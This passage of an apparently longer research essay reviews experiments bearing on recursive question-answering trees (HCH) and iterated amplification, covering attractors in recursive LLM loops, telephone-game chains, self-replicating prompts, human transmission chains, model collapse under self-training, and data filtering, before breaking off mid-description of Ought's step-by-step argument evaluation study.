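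In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) inserted a passage partway through a model's run and compared the result with an undisturbed run from the same prompt. He mostly used GPT-4o mini and fed its output back to it for 30 steps. In the main version, the model kept extending a single text instead of talking to a copy. He sorted the texts into clusters with an embedding model.

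Two undisturbed runs ended in different clusters about 35% of the time. One model with one opening can therefore reach several endpoints by chance alone, which affects how to interpret all the studies above. Inserting about 40 tokens (roughly 30 words) of text written to fit the context raised the rate of different endings to about 50%.

The disturbance lasted in more runs when the model could see the full text. When it could see only the last 12,000 characters, a 400-token insertion left 36% of the runs outside their original cluster at the end. With the full text visible, this rose to about half, and to 75–80% for insertions of 1,500 tokens or more. Those larger insertions initially displaced 96% of the runs, so only about a fifth of the displaced runs returned. Under the 12,000-character limit, the inserted passage soon dropped out of view, which probably explains some of the apparent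 resistance.

Kaplanski cautiously calls these patterns "attractor-like". His single-author preprint covers only one small model and a close relative from the same company, and a disturbance of 1,500 tokens is large enough that it could push a process out of a real basin of attraction. Still, his results suggest that stability depends on the combination of the model and its memory. A reader of the 30-turn experiment reported a compatible result from a tiny model that read only its own recent output. With a memory of 64 tokens, the model kept escaping from repetition, but with 256 tokens it got stuck and never recovered.

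For now, I would call the endpoints characteristic tendencies of particular models. "Attractor" is a reasonable hypothesis, but nobody has shown that a conversation between two copies returns to its usual state after being disturbed. Testing this would take little compute. Someone could run two copies for 200 turns, replace the message at turn 100 with one from an unrelated conversation, and count how many runs are back in their usual state by turn 150. Matched runs without the replacement would show how often the state changes by chance. Repeating the experiment with less and less of the history visible would show whether the return depends on the model or the transcript.

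## Experiments that pass a text along a chain of models or people

Each model or person in a transmission chain sees only the latest text, not a transcript of what came before. A single path through an HCH tree is much like this, because a Hugh ten levels down hasn't read the questions that led to his own, and the Hugh who receives his answer doesn't see how he reached it. The match isn't perfect, because Hugh usually splits a question instead of rewriting it, and he can still see his own question when the answers come back.

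Kaplanski also ran loops in which each output replaced the previous text instead of extending it. When he replaced the latest output with an unrelated passage, nearly every run ended in a different cluster than it did without the passage. As he warns, this mostly reflects the set-up, because the passage had overwritten all the text the model had. When he showed the model the passage for one step without letting it become the next text, only 12–32% of runs ended in a different cluster. By analogy, a Hugh who reads something distracting may well ignore it, but if he passes on the wrong question, the Hughs below him can't recover the right one.

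### Fifty steps of the telephone game

Perez and colleagues started their chains from 20 human-written texts: scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments. Every step in a chain used the same instruction: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write something new inspired by it, or continue it. They used six models and ran each combination of text, instruction and model five times, which made 1,800 chains of 50 steps. Software scored each text for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, length and difficulty (roughly the years of schooling a reader would need).

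One chain began with an angry comment to somebody who had sneered at the writer's service in Vietnam. After GPT-3.5 had rephrased it 50 times, it was a polite note ending a friendship, though the original had denied that any friendship existed. The complaint survived, but the insults and most of the details were gone. In separate chains starting from the same comment, 50 continuations produced a farewell to a dead friend, and 50 rounds of "inspiration" produced an appeal for authentic relationships.

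To estimate where the chains were heading, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line for each combination of model, task and property:

final value = I + s × initial value.

If s is 1, the differences between the starting texts remain in full. If s is 0, the starting value doesn't affect the final one. They defined an attractor's strength as 1 − s and its position as the value that the line leaves unchanged, I/(1 − s). In an invented example where I is 0.3 and s is 0.4 for positivity, the attractor has a strength of 0.6 and a position of 0.5. A text that starts at −0.5 would reach 0.1 after 50 steps and 0.34 after 100.

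Every combination had an attractor by this definition, but so would a chain that changed at random until its text no longer depended on its starting text. Its s would be near 0, which counts as a "strong" attractor, even if its final texts varied widely. For toxicity, the final texts did converge quickly on a narrow peak near zero. For positivity, the two Llama models produced two separate peaks. A single line puts the attractor somewhere between such peaks, where few texts may end up, so it doesn't capture the possibility of two basins.

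Looser instructions led to stronger attractors. Continuing a text had the strongest effect and rephrasing the weakest, with a 95% interval of 0.22 to 0.42 for the difference in strength. Part of this difference comes from the design, because each link passes on only its own continuation and the original text disappears after the first step. A cleaner follow-up with Llama 3 8B varied only the size of the changes the instruction asked for, from "very minor" to "radical". The attractors got stronger as the model's freedom increased, except for length, which the instruction hardly restricts. If people behave similarly, Hugh leaves less room for his copies' leanings when he asks for the side effects of one drug at one dose than when he asks them to "look into" the drug.

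A single step was a poor guide to the end of the chain. For example, a text's difficulty could stay about the same after one rewrite but change dramatically over many. With one starting text, Mistral 7B's output looked less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after the first step, but by the ninth step Llama's was much less toxic than Mistral's. Attractors estimated from the first ten steps were a better guide, roughly matching where the texts were after 50 steps, although Perez and colleagues judged the match by eye.

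This is mildly encouraging for learning about deep trees from shallow ones, but averages over many chains can hide sudden changes in one of them. In a chain about making xiangqi (Chinese chess) accessible to disabled players, Mistral's text jumped from 12 hashtags to 283 in a single step. By step 45 it was almost entirely hashtags and short descriptions of them. The text in this chain was still mostly hashtags even though, when texts like this got shorter again, they went back to about their original length, which looks like a return to an attractor in length.

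A real attractor can also be too slow to matter in a small tree. In the invented example, s = 0.4 over 50 steps means each step removes only about 2% of the remaining distance to the attractor, if the rate is constant. At that rate, 83% of the original distance would remain after ten levels, and less than 3% after 200.

### Paraphrases that go back and forth

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase English sentences 15 times in a row. The wording soon began to alternate. In one example, the filibuster "serves as a safeguard" that stops a majority from "dominating the minority". In the next version, it "acts as a protection" that stops the majority from "overpowering the minority". The "safeguard" wording then returns.

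They measured this with edit distance, the share of a text that has to change to turn it into another. Their periodicity score is 1 minus the average distance between each paraphrase and the one two steps earlier. It was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B and 0.83 for GPT-4o mini. An ordinary paraphrase differs from its source by about 0.68, which would correspond to a score of 0.32. A text that had stopped changing would score 1, so the score alone can't prove a cycle. The better evidence for a cycle is that the even-numbered paraphrases resembled each other, and so did the odd-numbered ones, while neighbouring paraphrases differed more.

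The instruction probably causes the cycle. A paraphrase has to differ from its source but mean the same thing, and the version from two steps back meets both conditions. When Wang and colleagues showed the model the last two versions and required the new paraphrase to differ from both, the cycle lengthened to three steps. Other reversible tasks, such as translating a text into another language and back, also produced two-step cycles.

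The cycle persisted when the experimenters switched randomly between four prompts or alternated between four models. It also persisted as they made word choice more random, until the text became nonsense. When they altered 5% of the text after every step, the score fell from 0.77 to 0.73 if they replaced words with synonyms, and to 0.62 if they swapped words around. This is fairly good evidence that the process returns to its cycle after small disturbances. The conversation experiments mostly lack evidence of this kind.

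Their selection method contributed to the stability. At each step, the model wrote ten candidates and the experimenters kept the most probable one, much as Griffiths and Kalish's learners always pass on their best guess. Picking a candidate at random weakened the cycle with little loss of meaning.

This attractor also seems fairly harmless, because the models with the strongest cycles tended to preserve the meaning best. A tree whose questions alternated between two wordings might therefore lose only variety.

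A different instruction can prevent a chain from settling. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, gave an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model the sentence "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations." In one loop, the model repeatedly rewrote the sentence to sound more natural while keeping its meaning. Over 50 steps, consecutive versions stayed very similar, and similarity to the original levelled off at about 0.75 on a scale where 1 means the same. In the other loop, the model repeatedly summarized the sentence and then negated its main idea "in an abstract way". Similarity to the original mostly stayed below 0.2, and no stable group of sentences formed.

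Exact negation is reversible, so on Wang and colleagues' account it might have produced another two-step cycle. The request for an abstract negation presumably lost too much information for the model to recover the earlier text. Tacheny concludes that the prompt, not the model, determines whether a loop settles. He tested only one model, so his experiment can't show that the choice of model doesn't matter. He also used only one starting sentence, so it can't show that different starts lead to the same place.

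Tacheny's wandering loop is compatible with the finding by Perez and colleagues that freedom strengthens attractors, because they tracked one property at a time while Tacheny tracked overall meaning. A chain can wander from music to silence to mathematics while becoming steadily more cheerful. This resembles Charlie Steiner's worry about moods that persist whatever the topic.

### How a chain brings out a bias

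*Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applied the theory of iterated learning to language models. The models learned in context, from examples in the prompt, so their weights did not change between generations. The theory's predictions held up in tests with several models. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025), a study of artificial languages, summarizes the main result as a gradual amplification of subtle biases the models already had.

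This can be consistent with the theorem that a chain of learners who sample their hypotheses converges to their prior, because a bias can appear to grow without any learner becoming more biased. In Griffiths and Kalish's two-language example, each learner's prior gives language 1 a probability of 60%. If the chain starts with language 2, the chance that a learner holds language 1 is 36% after one step, 50% after two and 56% after three, and it levels off at 60%. The first learner's answer mostly reflects the evidence, and later answers increasingly reflect the shared prior.

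A chain of learners who always pass on their best guess can go well past the prior. Its bias grows at first, as it does in a chain that only returns to the prior. The direction of change over a few steps therefore won't show whether a tree is only taking Hugh back to the opinions he started with or making them more extreme.

Perez and colleagues avoided this framework because it isn't clear that language models have priors in the sense that people do. Their method needs only a score for each text, but it can't predict where a chain will end until someone has run part of it.

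### Texts that copy themselves

In *Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models*, Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues at LMU Munich (2024) looked for texts that reproduce themselves. They repeatedly gave each of three small models its own latest output as the next prompt, with no other task. They counted a chain as settled once the same text had appeared at least four times at regular intervals. Qwen, with half a billion parameters, took a median of 13 steps to settle, and TinyDolphin, with 1.1 billion, took 21. Mistral, with 7 billion, lasted 191 steps on average.

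TinyDolphin's chain started from a random string of letters and numbers. Its reply was that it didn't understand, and its outputs soon included thanks for its own offers of help. Mistral's chain started from the question of whether AI will take over the world. By step 119, its outputs were repeating that ethical collaboration is essential, sometimes with "vital" in place of "essential". These small variations kept resetting the count of exact copies, so the chain's meaning had settled well before its wording could.

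Stenzel and colleagues also let several models share a pool of texts. At each step, a randomly chosen model read one text with one or more of the others as context, and its reply replaced that text. When Qwen and TinyDolphin shared a pool of five texts, the texts became almost identical. The main remaining difference was that TinyDolphin began each reply with a space, while Qwen removed the space and added a line break at the end.

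When all three models shared a multilingual pool, English took over because TinyDolphin answered in English whatever the language of the prompt. A mix of models therefore doesn't guarantee varied output, since one model's fixed habit can spread to the rest. Another pool started with three passages from the Declaration of Human Rights, and after hundreds of messages it had settled on analyzing a faulty piece of web-page code.

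These texts resemble cousin_it's universal answer in that readers who receive them write them again. They arose from starting points as arbitrary as a random string, without anyone searching for a persuasive text. Mistral's version survived paraphrase, so it did not depend on its exact wording. Self-copying therefore seems easier to reach than one might have hoped.

The main difference from a question-answering tree is that the readers had no other task. A universal answer has to take over a Hugh who is working on something else, such as whether lemma A is true. An offer of help would spread badly there, because he would notice that it doesn't answer his question. A more relevant experiment would give each model its own question along with the self-copying text and count how often the text ends up in the answer. The three models are also tiny by current standards, and the largest resisted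 for much longer than the others.

### Chains of people

The nodes of HCH are people, and chain experiments with people are much older than language models. In experiments that the psychologist Frederic Bartlett published in 1932, each participant reconstructed something from memory, and the next participant had to remember that reconstruction. Bartlett concluded that the reproductions became more consistent with the participants' biases along the chain.

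Kalish, Thomas Griffiths and Stephan Lewandowsky made this more precise in 2007. Each participant learned from examples how one quantity depends on another, then took a test, and the test answers became the next participant's examples. Within a few generations, the answers typically showed one quantity rising in proportion to the other, whatever relationship the chain had started with. Dallinger's *Transmitting functions*, a software demonstration based on the experiment, describes this as a return to the learners' prior beliefs.

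A straight line is a sensible default for someone who has seen only a few noisy examples, since many pairs of quantities do rise together. But if the right answer is unusual, such as a curve that falls and then rises, a chain like this will lose it, even though every participant honestly reports what they learned. For a deep tree, this is probably the most worrying result in the research on people, because it can happen without carelessness, persuasion or strange text.

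These chains show what participants have in common, since each link is a different person. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that most iterated-learning studies assume learners with the same biases, and that the effects of mixing different biases are an open question. HCH avoids this question by using only Hugh, but his personal quirks would then shape the outcome too. A chain in which one person receives their own earlier answers after forgetting them would be a closer match to HCH.

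Chains of models are an uncertain substitute for chains of people. Perez and colleagues cite earlier work in which chains of models showed human-like biases, for example in how they handled gender stereotypes and information about threats. They also cite a study in which models had a strong bias towards factual information, a bias that people don't share. A chain of models might therefore be more accurate than a chain of people on some questions, for reasons unrelated to Hugh.

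### Time, sources and a reason to get it right

Hugh would have advantages over the links in these chains. He has a day or even two weeks per question, while the models wrote each new version in one go. He can also ask several copies and compare their replies. A link usually had one text and no way to check it. Hugh also wants the right answer. The models in the paraphrasing chains had instructions to keep the meaning, but nobody checked between steps that they had done so, and a version that dropped an important detail could still go on to the next link.

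A second source could greatly reduce drift even if only a few links had access to it. In the invented example with s = 0.4, the text eventually loses all trace of the original. Suppose that one link in ten, chosen at random, works from the original text instead of the latest version. If each step still removes about 2% of the distance to the attractor, the texts will on average stay about 84% as far from the attractor as the original was, however long the chain gets. Hugh could arrange something similar by passing the top question down word for word with each subquestion.

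Motivation and time are harder to put into a formula, but an experimenter could vary both. Each chain could pass along a puzzle whose solution depends on six or seven stated facts, and the last person would have to solve it from the version they receive. Some chains would get two minutes per person and others an hour, and some would earn a bonus if the last person solved the puzzle. If the extra time and the bonus hardly helped, shared habits would look much harder for a careful Hugh to resist.

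## Experiments that train models on their own output

The model stayed fixed in the chains above, but recursive self-training changes it at every step. HCH involves no training, so these experiments apply directly to the distillation step of iterated amplification and only indirectly to the ideal tree. They matter in practice because a developer who wanted something like HCH would probably have to distil repeatedly, and each round would pass on the model's abilities only through a limited set of examples.

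### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

The simplest version of the problem uses a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, with variance σ². Draw M samples from it, fit a new curve to their mean and variance, throw the samples away, and draw M new ones from the new curve. Any set of samples lies slightly closer to its own mean than to the true mean, so the fitted variance comes out a little low on average. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, give the standard factor for one fit, which is (M − 1)/M. After n generations the expected variance is therefore

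σ² × (1 − 1/M)^n.

With M = 100, the curve loses about 3% of its variance in 3 generations and 63% in 100.

Dividing by M − 1 instead of M when computing the variance removes this bias, so the expected variance stays at σ². But *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that the actual variance still goes to zero with probability 1. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves a similar result for any sample size of at least three and gives bounds on the speed of collapse.

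The average variance across runs can stay constant even though the variance in every run eventually shrinks to zero. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a few runs in which it grows enormously keep the average from falling. With M = 100, the median run has lost about 64% of its variance after 100 generations with the correction, and about 87% without it.

Rare outcomes disappear much faster than the total spread shrinks. Shumailov and colleagues also considered discrete outcomes, where each generation copies the proportions in the previous sample. An outcome with a probability below 1/M will appear less than once, on average, in a sample of M, and once it is missing from a sample, it never comes back. The table gives the approximate chance that an outcome has vanished from a large dataset, for different frequencies in the original data.

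| Appearances in the original data | Gone after 1 generation | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 63% | 84% |
| 5 | 1% | 10% | 42% |
| 20 | 0% | 0% | 3% |

So after three generations the overall variance has hardly changed, but most of the outcomes that appeared only once are gone. Unlike in the two-state chain, where a shallow test revealed very little about the return rate, a shallow test here can reveal a lot if it counts rare items instead of measuring the average.

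### From church towers to jackrabbits

Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare cases early model collapse. In late model collapse, the model's distribution barely resembles the original and often has much less variance. They looked for both in OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards.

They first fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. For each 64-token block of that text, the tuned model then generated the next 64 tokens, which gave an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset and used it to generate another, and so on to generation 9. They ran each experiment five times.

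They measured the damage with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real text had lowered it from 115 to 34. Later generations that trained without any of the original data lost 20 to 28 points of this gain. The loss was only minor when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data. But these models trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the original data may not account for the whole difference.

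One prompt was about the builders of medieval church towers. The first model continued it with a somewhat confused passage about revival architecture. By generation 5 the continuation had become a list of languages, and by generation 9 it was a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

The later models produced more text that was very likely under the original model, which fits the loss of rare content. They also produced some text that the original model would almost never have generated. Shumailov and colleagues attribute this unlikely text to errors that each generation inherited from the last and added to.

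The models generated text with beam search, which probably sped up the narrowing. Beam search keeps several candidate continuations and returns the most probable, so each model passed on something close to its best guess. Griffiths and Kalish's learners also exaggerated their preferences when they chose their best guess. Repetition wasn't the whole explanation, because penalizing repeated phrases made the models perform even worse.

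### Keeping the old data

In most of these set-ups, each generation's training data replaces the previous generation's. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with adding the new data to the old. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on a collection of children's stories. They had each model write a new collection of the same size, then trained a fresh model either on the new stories alone or on all the stories so far, including the originals.

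The error on the original stories rose with each generation when new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when new stories were added to the old ones. This held for every model size and for both levels of randomness used to generate the stories. When new stories replaced old ones, the error rose faster if the writing was less random.

An accumulating dataset also gets bigger, which might have explained the difference. In a control experiment, each model trained only on the latest model's stories, but on as many of them as an accumulated dataset would contain. The models still got worse, though more slowly.

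They explained the result with a linear model, where the learner predicts a number from d inputs. Each generation contributes T examples whose answers contain noise with variance σ². Earlier researchers had proved that with replacement, the test error after n fits is

σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that with accumulation it is

σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

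which never exceeds σ²d/(T − d − 1) × π²/6. The i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the data when it arrives, so its noise shifts the fit by 1/i as much, and squaring this gives 1/i². The table shows the error in multiples of σ²d/(T − d − 1), the error after a single fit to real data. The middle column is the control with ever-larger synthetic datasets, where the terms are 1/i instead of 1/i².

| Number of fits | Replace | Replace with ever more synthetic data | Accumulate |
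|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.83 | 1.36 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
| Limit | none | none | 1.64 |

Keeping the original samples helps the bell curve just as much. Turgeman and Tirer show that if those samples stay in the pool, the expected variance never falls below 1 − 2/M of its original value, where M is now the number of original samples. With 100 original samples, the expected variance falls by at most 2%, even if the model generates all later samples. Discarding the original samples reduces it by 63% over 100 generations.

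Accumulation helped less with images. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, a type of image generator, on photographs of celebrities. With replacement, every generated face eventually looked the same. With accumulation, the error still rose slowly, and the model kept major differences such as gender but apparently stopped generating glasses and accessories. Avoiding runaway error doesn't guarantee that rare content survives. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) adds that accumulating so much synthetic data still leaves the final model worse than one trained only on real data.

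The "real" data here were original children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but what mattered was that they came from outside the loop.

New outside data helps further. In Turgeman and Tirer's model, each new batch mixes real samples with samples from the current curve, and the learner can't tell which are which. They proved that the fitted curve converges to the true one exactly when a certain sum is infinite. Each batch's term in the sum is its fraction of real samples multiplied by its share of the pool so far. If all batches are the same size, any fixed fraction of real data above zero is enough. A fraction that shrinks toward zero can also be enough if it shrinks slowly, such as 1/log t at round t, but 1/√t shrinks too fast.

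Convergence can take a very long time, though. If the model writes less than half of each batch, the estimate of the mean improves about as fast as it would with purely real data. Above half, the improvement slows. When the model writes 90%, the recursion implies that halving the squared error takes about 32 times as many rounds, compared with twice as many for purely real data.

### Eight meanings of "collapse"

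Some of the disagreement in this field is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions. Under three of them, a model has collapsed if its error on real data gets catastrophically worse, gets worse at all, or grows without limit. Under four others, which concern the shape of the distribution, it has collapsed if the variance goes to zero, distinct clusters merge or vanish, rare data disappears, or the model invents data unlike anything in the original. Under the last, it has collapsed if the relationship between the amount of data and performance changes, for example because extra data helps less than it used to.

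The same result can count as collapse under one definition and not under another. Alemohammad and colleagues trained an image generator on its own output. Its error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off, which they called collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues looked at a similar levelling off and concluded that the models had avoided collapse, because the error stayed bounded.

Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in the bell-curve theorem. Shumailov and colleagues had also proved that the expected distance between the original curve and the fitted one grows without limit. That growth comes entirely from the mean, not from the vanishing tails. The mean takes a small random step at each generation, and nothing pulls it back. With 100 samples per generation and the corrected variance formula, the fitted mean's root-mean-square distance from the true mean after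 100 generations is one standard deviation of the original curve.

A distilled model's answers could become less varied, or they could move away from what the human would say. Only the second is drift in the sense used for deep trees, though the first can lead to it if the model loses a rare but important line of reasoning.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the catastrophic predictions depend on unrealistic conditions. In practice, developers don't discard existing internet data after training a model, and they use ever more data and filter it better. Schaeffer's group expects that error won't grow without limit, but they think models will lose some rare data and possibly some distinct clusters, though they can't say how much.

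They also argue that it matters how long collapse takes. In the model with a list of separate outcomes, they estimate that the expected time until only one outcome remains is proportional to the size of the dataset times its entropy, a measure of variety. They conclude that, with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. The formula seems to overstate the effect of variety. A standard result from population genetics puts the average time at no more than about twice the number of samples, however varied they are, because by then every item descends from a single original. Their conclusion still holds for a dataset the size of the internet.

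Amplification differs from the case Schaeffer and colleagues had in mind, in which developers train new models on a web that happens to contain synthetic text. In amplification, developers deliberately generate new answers in each round for the next model to imitate. Human supervision is expensive, so the datasets may be small. It is also less clear than with web text whether the old answers should stay in the training data.

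### Choosing what the next model sees

Another defence is to filter the model's output before training on it. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a model to calculate the five eigenvalues of a matrix, which summarize how the matrix stretches space. The task has exact answers, so they could measure how much of the model's output was accurate.

The model's single best attempt was within 1% of the right answer 20.2% of the time. When it kept 50 candidate answers, at least one was that close 60.4% of the time, but the candidate it assigned the highest probability was that close only 19.2% of the time. The model's confidence often failed to pick out a good answer when it had produced one.

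For an idealized classifier with unlimited data and two possible labels, Feng and colleagues worked out how good a filter has to be. Suppose that it keeps a correct example with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. Training on what remains gives perfect accuracy if the share of wrong labels before filtering is below

1/(1 + ψ/φ),

and zero accuracy if it is above. The condition simply says that correct examples must outnumber wrong ones after filtering. A filter that keeps 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones can cope with up to 75% wrong labels. One that can't tell the difference copes with up to 50%, which is where training would break down with no filter at all.

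The ratio φ/ψ also determines how much a single check improves an answer's odds in Aksu's analysis. Training on a huge number of examples works like a very large vote, so it probably can't remove mistakes that dominate a particular kind of question.

A more capable model isn't necessarily better at selecting training data. When Feng and colleagues used Llama 2 to write news summaries, training on the summaries Llama 3 selected gave worse results than training on those Llama 2 selected.

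In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) study what repeated filtering does in the long run. Their verifier accepts an example if it fits the verifier's beliefs about the truth closely enough. They proved that, for a linear model, retraining on accepted examples eventually brings the model to the centre of those beliefs. With a stricter verifier, the model reaches the same point at a different speed.

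Early results can be misleading here too. Suppose the truth is at 0, the model starts at 10, and the verifier is centred on −3. As the model moves toward the verifier, its error falls from 10 to 0 and then rises to 3. If the verifier were centred on 3 instead, the error would fall to 3 and stop there. In both cases, the first few rounds would show steady improvement.

The improvement can still be large. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own output, filtered by a verifier. The final model's digits looked comparable to those from a model trained on all 60,000 images in the collection. Without the filter, the digits became badly distorted. The extra quality presumably came from information about digits already in the verifier.

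### Ten generations with a misleading start

Experiments by Guo and colleagues give the clearest example of early improvement in a language model. They used two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. In each of ten generations, the current model wrote 50,000 continuations of short prompts, and the researchers then trained the base model on them to produce the next generation.

The experiment compared three ways of choosing the training text. One kept everything, another kept a random 70%, and the third kept the 70% that a larger model, LLaMA-2-13B, scored highest on three tasks. The tasks tested whether a reader could answer questions from a passage, whether its statements were consistent, and whether a summary preserved its meaning.

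Their main measure was compositionality, which is high when sentences with similar meanings also have similar structures. For example, "Mary gave a book to John" and "The teacher gave a prize to the student" are similar in both meaning and structure. The measure is a correlation, and human text scored 0.43. The table shows the results for LLaMA-2 and the number of different words in the unfiltered text.

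| Generation | Compositionality, unfiltered | Compositionality, task filter | Different words, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.41 | 0.41 | 28,412 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 26,831 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 23,247 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 19,863 |
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 16,541 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 14,209 |

With random filtering, compositionality ended at 0.33, about the same as with no filter. Only the task filter sustained compositionality. Mistral showed the same pattern. Without a filter, its compositionality rose to 0.48 and then fell to 0.34.

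An experimenter who stopped at generation 3 would have concluded that self-training makes language more systematic. They would also have found no significant difference between filtered and unfiltered text, so they might have dropped the filter to save money. In a separate test, where the models translated sentences into logical notation, accuracy also rose and then fell, from 34% to 39% and then to 21%.

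The rise might have happened only because the first generations cleaned up messy human text. To check this, Guo and colleagues started another series from artificial text with perfectly regular grammar. Compositionality began at 0.52, rose slightly to 0.54 and ended at 0.33. This rise is small, but it suggests that cleaning up wasn't the whole cause. They propose that repeated learning favours simple patterns, which at first makes language more orderly and later makes it too simple to express much.

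Other signs of trouble were visible from the start. The vocabulary had already shrunk by 18% at generation 3. By generation 10, the rarest quarter of sentence constructions had kept only 32% of its original diversity, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Rhetorical questions were among the first to disappear. The models also regularized unusual verbs, producing sentences such as "She wringed the cloth and hung it on the line." As in the calculation with separate outcomes, counting rare items revealed the problem earlier than an average score did.

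Guo and colleagues describe the final state as an attractor. Some evidence supports this: the series that began with artificial grammar ended close to the others, and five runs with different random seeds ended within a narrow range. However, compositionality was still falling at generation 10, and they estimated that the process would have needed about 17 generations to get 95% of the way to the final state. Nobody disturbed a finished model to see whether it would return to that state.

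There are also reasons to be cautious about the task filter's success. Filtered compositionality peaked at 0.51 and then fell to 0.48, so it may have been declining slowly. The evaluator was nearly twice the size of the models it judged, though an evaluator from an unrelated family gave almost the same final result, 0.47. Neither evaluator was a copy of the model that wrote the text, so these results leave out the case that matters most for a tree of identical nodes.

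### Does deliberation anchor the model?

Each round of amplification adds some human deliberation before the next distillation, so the process isn't pure self-training. The question is whether this deliberation corrects more errors than distillation introduces.

A small extension of the linear model shows what is at stake. Suppose that each distillation adds one unit of squared error, measured from the answers that the human would endorse, and that deliberation first removes a fraction g of the error already present. If e is the error after one round, the error after the next is

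e' = (1 − g)e + 1,

which settles at 1/g. If deliberation removes 20% of the error per round, the total levels off at 5 units. If it removes 2%, the total levels off at 50, and if it removes nothing, the error grows forever, as it does when synthetic data replaces real data. After three rounds, the first two cases would stand at 2.4 and 2.9 units, which could be hard to tell apart.

The size of g should depend heavily on the type of question. The eigenvalue task is a favourable case. The five eigenvalues of a matrix must add up to the sum of the numbers on its diagonal, so a human who knew this could reject most of the wrong candidates with a few additions. This check relies on arithmetic instead of the model's opinion and works equally well in round 1 and round 100, so deliberation can serve as an outside anchor here without any new data.

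For a question about political economy, the human might be able to check the copies' answers only against other answers from the same copies. If those answers share a mistake, reading more of them could make the human more confident in it. Deliberation would then remove little error, or even add some.

In Yi and colleagues' result, the model converges to the beliefs of a verifier whose beliefs are fixed. That seems ideal when the verifier is the human whose judgment the model should reflect, provided the human's beliefs are fixed too. But the human in amplification forms a view after reading the model's answers, so the beliefs the model converges toward can change as the model changes. They stay fixed only to the extent that the human would reject a bad answer without help.

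The most reliable remedy in the collapse experiments is to keep the original data, which in those experiments is the best available. This is awkward to apply to amplification, where the original answers are the worst because they come from a human without useful help. Keeping them all would protect the model from some errors but pull it back toward what the unaided human could do. A compromise would be to keep the old questions but answer them again with better helpers, and to keep old answers only where something independent, such as a proof or a measurement, has confirmed them.

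Rare but valuable habits need separate protection because they can disappear by chance. Suppose that in one of 50,000 training examples, the human notices that a question rests on a false assumption and refuses to divide it up. Even if a model imitated this perfectly, a new set of 50,000 examples from it would have a 37% chance of containing no such case. A human who takes part in every round can restore the habit, but if the developer saves labour by training a model to replace the human too, nobody will be there to notice the loss.

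## Experiments that split questions into recursive subquestions

The most direct evidence of how much error a person's deliberation removes comes from small question-answering trees that people and language models have run. Most of these trees stop at depth 3 or earlier, and the longer processes are chains rather than trees.

### Ten minutes per programmer

*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans) describes an experiment in which 103 volunteer programmers worked in relay between September and November 2018. They worked on problems from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles that usually require code. Each player had ten minutes with the notes and code that earlier players had left, then passed everything on to someone new. The players formed chains with no branching, the longest of which had 41 people.

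The players started 40 problems and solved four. This result is less bad than it sounds, partly because many problems got less time than a single programmer might have needed. The players spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, and one player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. They also had little chance to get better at handing over work, and nobody ran a proper comparison with people working alone.

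The longest chain failed at least partly because one line of code set the first digit of a number incorrectly. The mistake was still there when the last player finished. To find it, a player had to understand both the problem and a fairly large program in ten minutes. In the two-state chain, this error would have a very low return rate because of the time limit rather than carelessness.

One player recalled opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole turn reading. The same player made the most progress on self-contained jobs, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. So the quality of the handover seems to have mattered a lot. Goldhaber thought little could be concluded about the larger question, because the choice of problems, the teams and the software could each have caused the failures.

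### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought, a research nonprofit that contributed to the relay project, later tested a structure closer to a tree. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) tests whether people who each see only one step of an argument can together tell whether its conclusion is true.

An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built an argument for the claim, whether it was true or false, and another expert chose quotes from the review to rebut it. The judges hadn't read the review. At depth 0 they saw only the claim, and at depth 1 they also saw the quotes for and against it. At depth 2 the claim rested on about three subclaims, each with its own quotes. Some judges assessed whether the subclaims, if true, would establish the claim, and others assessed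 whether the quotes established a particular subclaim. The method accepted a claim only if the judges found every step likely to be valid.

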